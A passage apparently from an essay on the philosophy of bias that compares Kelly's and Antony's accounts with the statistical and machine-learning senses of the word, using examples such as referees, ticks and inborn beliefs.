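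The word "overconfidence" also covers several errors. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. On difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they did but mistakenly think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. A claim that people are biased therefore needs to specify what they are judging, what their judgements are compared with, and how the researcher grouped the answers.

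### Kelly's account: departing from a norm

According to the research project Combatting Bias, "bias" entered English in the 1570s as a term for balls weighted on one side, which curve as they roll. In his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly tries to find what the word's many later uses have in common, and proposes that bias involves a "systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A judge who favors one race departs from the norm of impartiality, and a bent coin departs from the standard set by a fair one. Only the judge deserves criticism, so Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word from a neutral one.

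Statistical bias fits this definition well. The standard is the true value, and the departure is systematic because it remains after averaging over many samples. Kelly distinguishes biased processes from biased outcomes. In an example from Public Discourse (2023), a sample drawn from a single city happens to represent the United States perfectly. Statisticians make a similar distinction between an estimator and an estimate.

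The review of Kelly's *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that many systematic errors are not biases. Suppose a basketball referee always penalizes the attacker for a certain kind of collision that is the defender's fault, and treats both teams equally. The reviewer calls this referee incompetent but not biased. Kelly discusses people who keep making the same mistake in long division, and replies that he is offering a sharper version of the concept, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. A statistician would side with Kelly about the referee, because if we score a foul by the attacker as 1 and a foul by the defender as 0, the referee's calls are too high on average.

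Being right on average is less clearly a norm people ought to follow. The reviewer argues that the real norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, which can be misleading through no fault of the believer. The two norms can conflict. In the coin example, the posterior mean fits the evidence, given the prior, but is statistically biased. Kelly accepts that following one norm can require departing from another, so we cannot tell from his definition alone whether a shrunken estimate is a mistake.

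The most plausible norm for inductive bias to violate is treating like cases alike, which Kelly calls symmetry. A learner that prefers one hypothesis to another when both fit the data treats them differently without evidence. But a learner that strictly obeyed this norm would be like Mitchell's, whose vote was tied on every unseen email. A norm that makes learning impossible is a poor guide to reasoning, so inductive bias fits Kelly's account only in the neutral sense.

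Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense and argues that distinguishing neutral from evaluative senses does not save Kelly's account from counterexamples. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Machine learning researchers have used "bias" neutrally since 1980, which supports his point about usage. Berker could answer that they created a separate technical term, much as Yudkowsky says that the statistical and psychological uses share only a word.

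Waters and Honenberger (2025) develop Kelly's idea of symmetry by proposing *bias as asymmetry* as a definition for AI systems. They distinguish biases in errors, inequalities and processes, and argue that each can be good, bad or inevitable. Statistical bias is an asymmetry between the total amounts of error in each direction, so an unbiased estimate can still err much more often on one side. The circus statistician's estimate was far too low 99% of the time, yet it was unbiased because a few enormous overestimates balanced the rest.

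### Antony's account: inquiry needs bias

In *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), the philosopher Louise Antony argues that a person's limited experience always fits many hypotheses, so people could not learn anything without an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others. Children, for example, master a language by about age four from evidence that does not determine its grammar. Noam Chomsky proposed that they can do this because they are born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Antony concludes that bias is not bad in itself, and that the harmful cases come from using ordinary biases in the wrong environment.

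Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes shaded circles on a flat page that people see as bumps and hollows because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is usually right outdoors but misleads people about the page. A deep-sea animal living where light came from below would do better with the opposite assumption. Johnson defends an account similar to Antony's and considers Mitchell's inductive bias perhaps its closest historical counterpart.

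This argument is convincing for inductive bias and agrees with Mitchell's result, but it does not show that statistical bias is harmless or necessary. The passenger who used the longest wait for a bus could remove the estimate's statistical bias by rescaling, and did not need that bias to learn. Kelly makes a related objection in *In Defense of Bias*, arguing that many typical biases occur even when the evidence settles the answer. For example, a referee may see a foul clearly and still favor the home team.

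The need for some inductive bias also doesn't justify any particular one. Antony discusses the human tendency to treat members of a group as sharing a hidden nature. Most adults accept the statement "ticks carry Lyme disease", although very few ticks do. The same habit can lead people to judge a whole ethnic or religious group by the acts of a tiny minority. Antony blames an unjust social environment for such results. That seems only partly right, because anyone who concludes that most ticks are infected would be wrong even in a just society. Treating every tick as dangerous may still be sensible, since checking takes little effort and the disease is serious. A hiker, like the artillery officer, can take the precaution without believing that most ticks are infected.

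A separate question is whether a useful built-in belief counts as knowledge. Kelly imagines someone born with the correct belief that a certain kind of animal is dangerous. He thinks this belief can be knowledge, because evolution made it reliable and its truth is no accident. The review of *Bias* replies with the example of a man who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. Blindfolded, he points north correctly ten times in a row without being told whether he is right, and the reviewer denies that he knows where north is. Both sides agree that the man is accurate, so the statistical measures in this debate cannot settle whether he has knowledge.

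Other recent work asks which biases are justified. Some philosophers argue that because data never determine a unique answer, value judgements shape machine-learning algorithms from beginning to end. Sterkenburg finds this too sweeping and looks for reasons to choose an algorithm that concern only learning the truth. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026) distinguishes a system's neutral tendency to produce some kind of output from incorrect results and from unfair or illegal ones. An inductive bias is a tendency of this kind, and a court cannot tell from its presence alone whether the system's results are wrong or unfair.

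Antony makes an exception for biases of interest, such as a tobacco company's wish to find that smoking is harmless. By Mitchell's definition, choosing a hypothesis because one wants it to be true is an inductive bias like any other. But facts about the world don't shape such a preference, so it leads to the truth only by luck. Antony's remedy is to have research done by people with different interests. Statistically, this turns a shared error into scatter. If researchers' wishes bias their conclusions in unrelated directions, combining many studies cancels much of the error. But if they all want the same result, adding studies is like adding respondents to the poll about the Emperor's height, and the average settles on the wrong answer.
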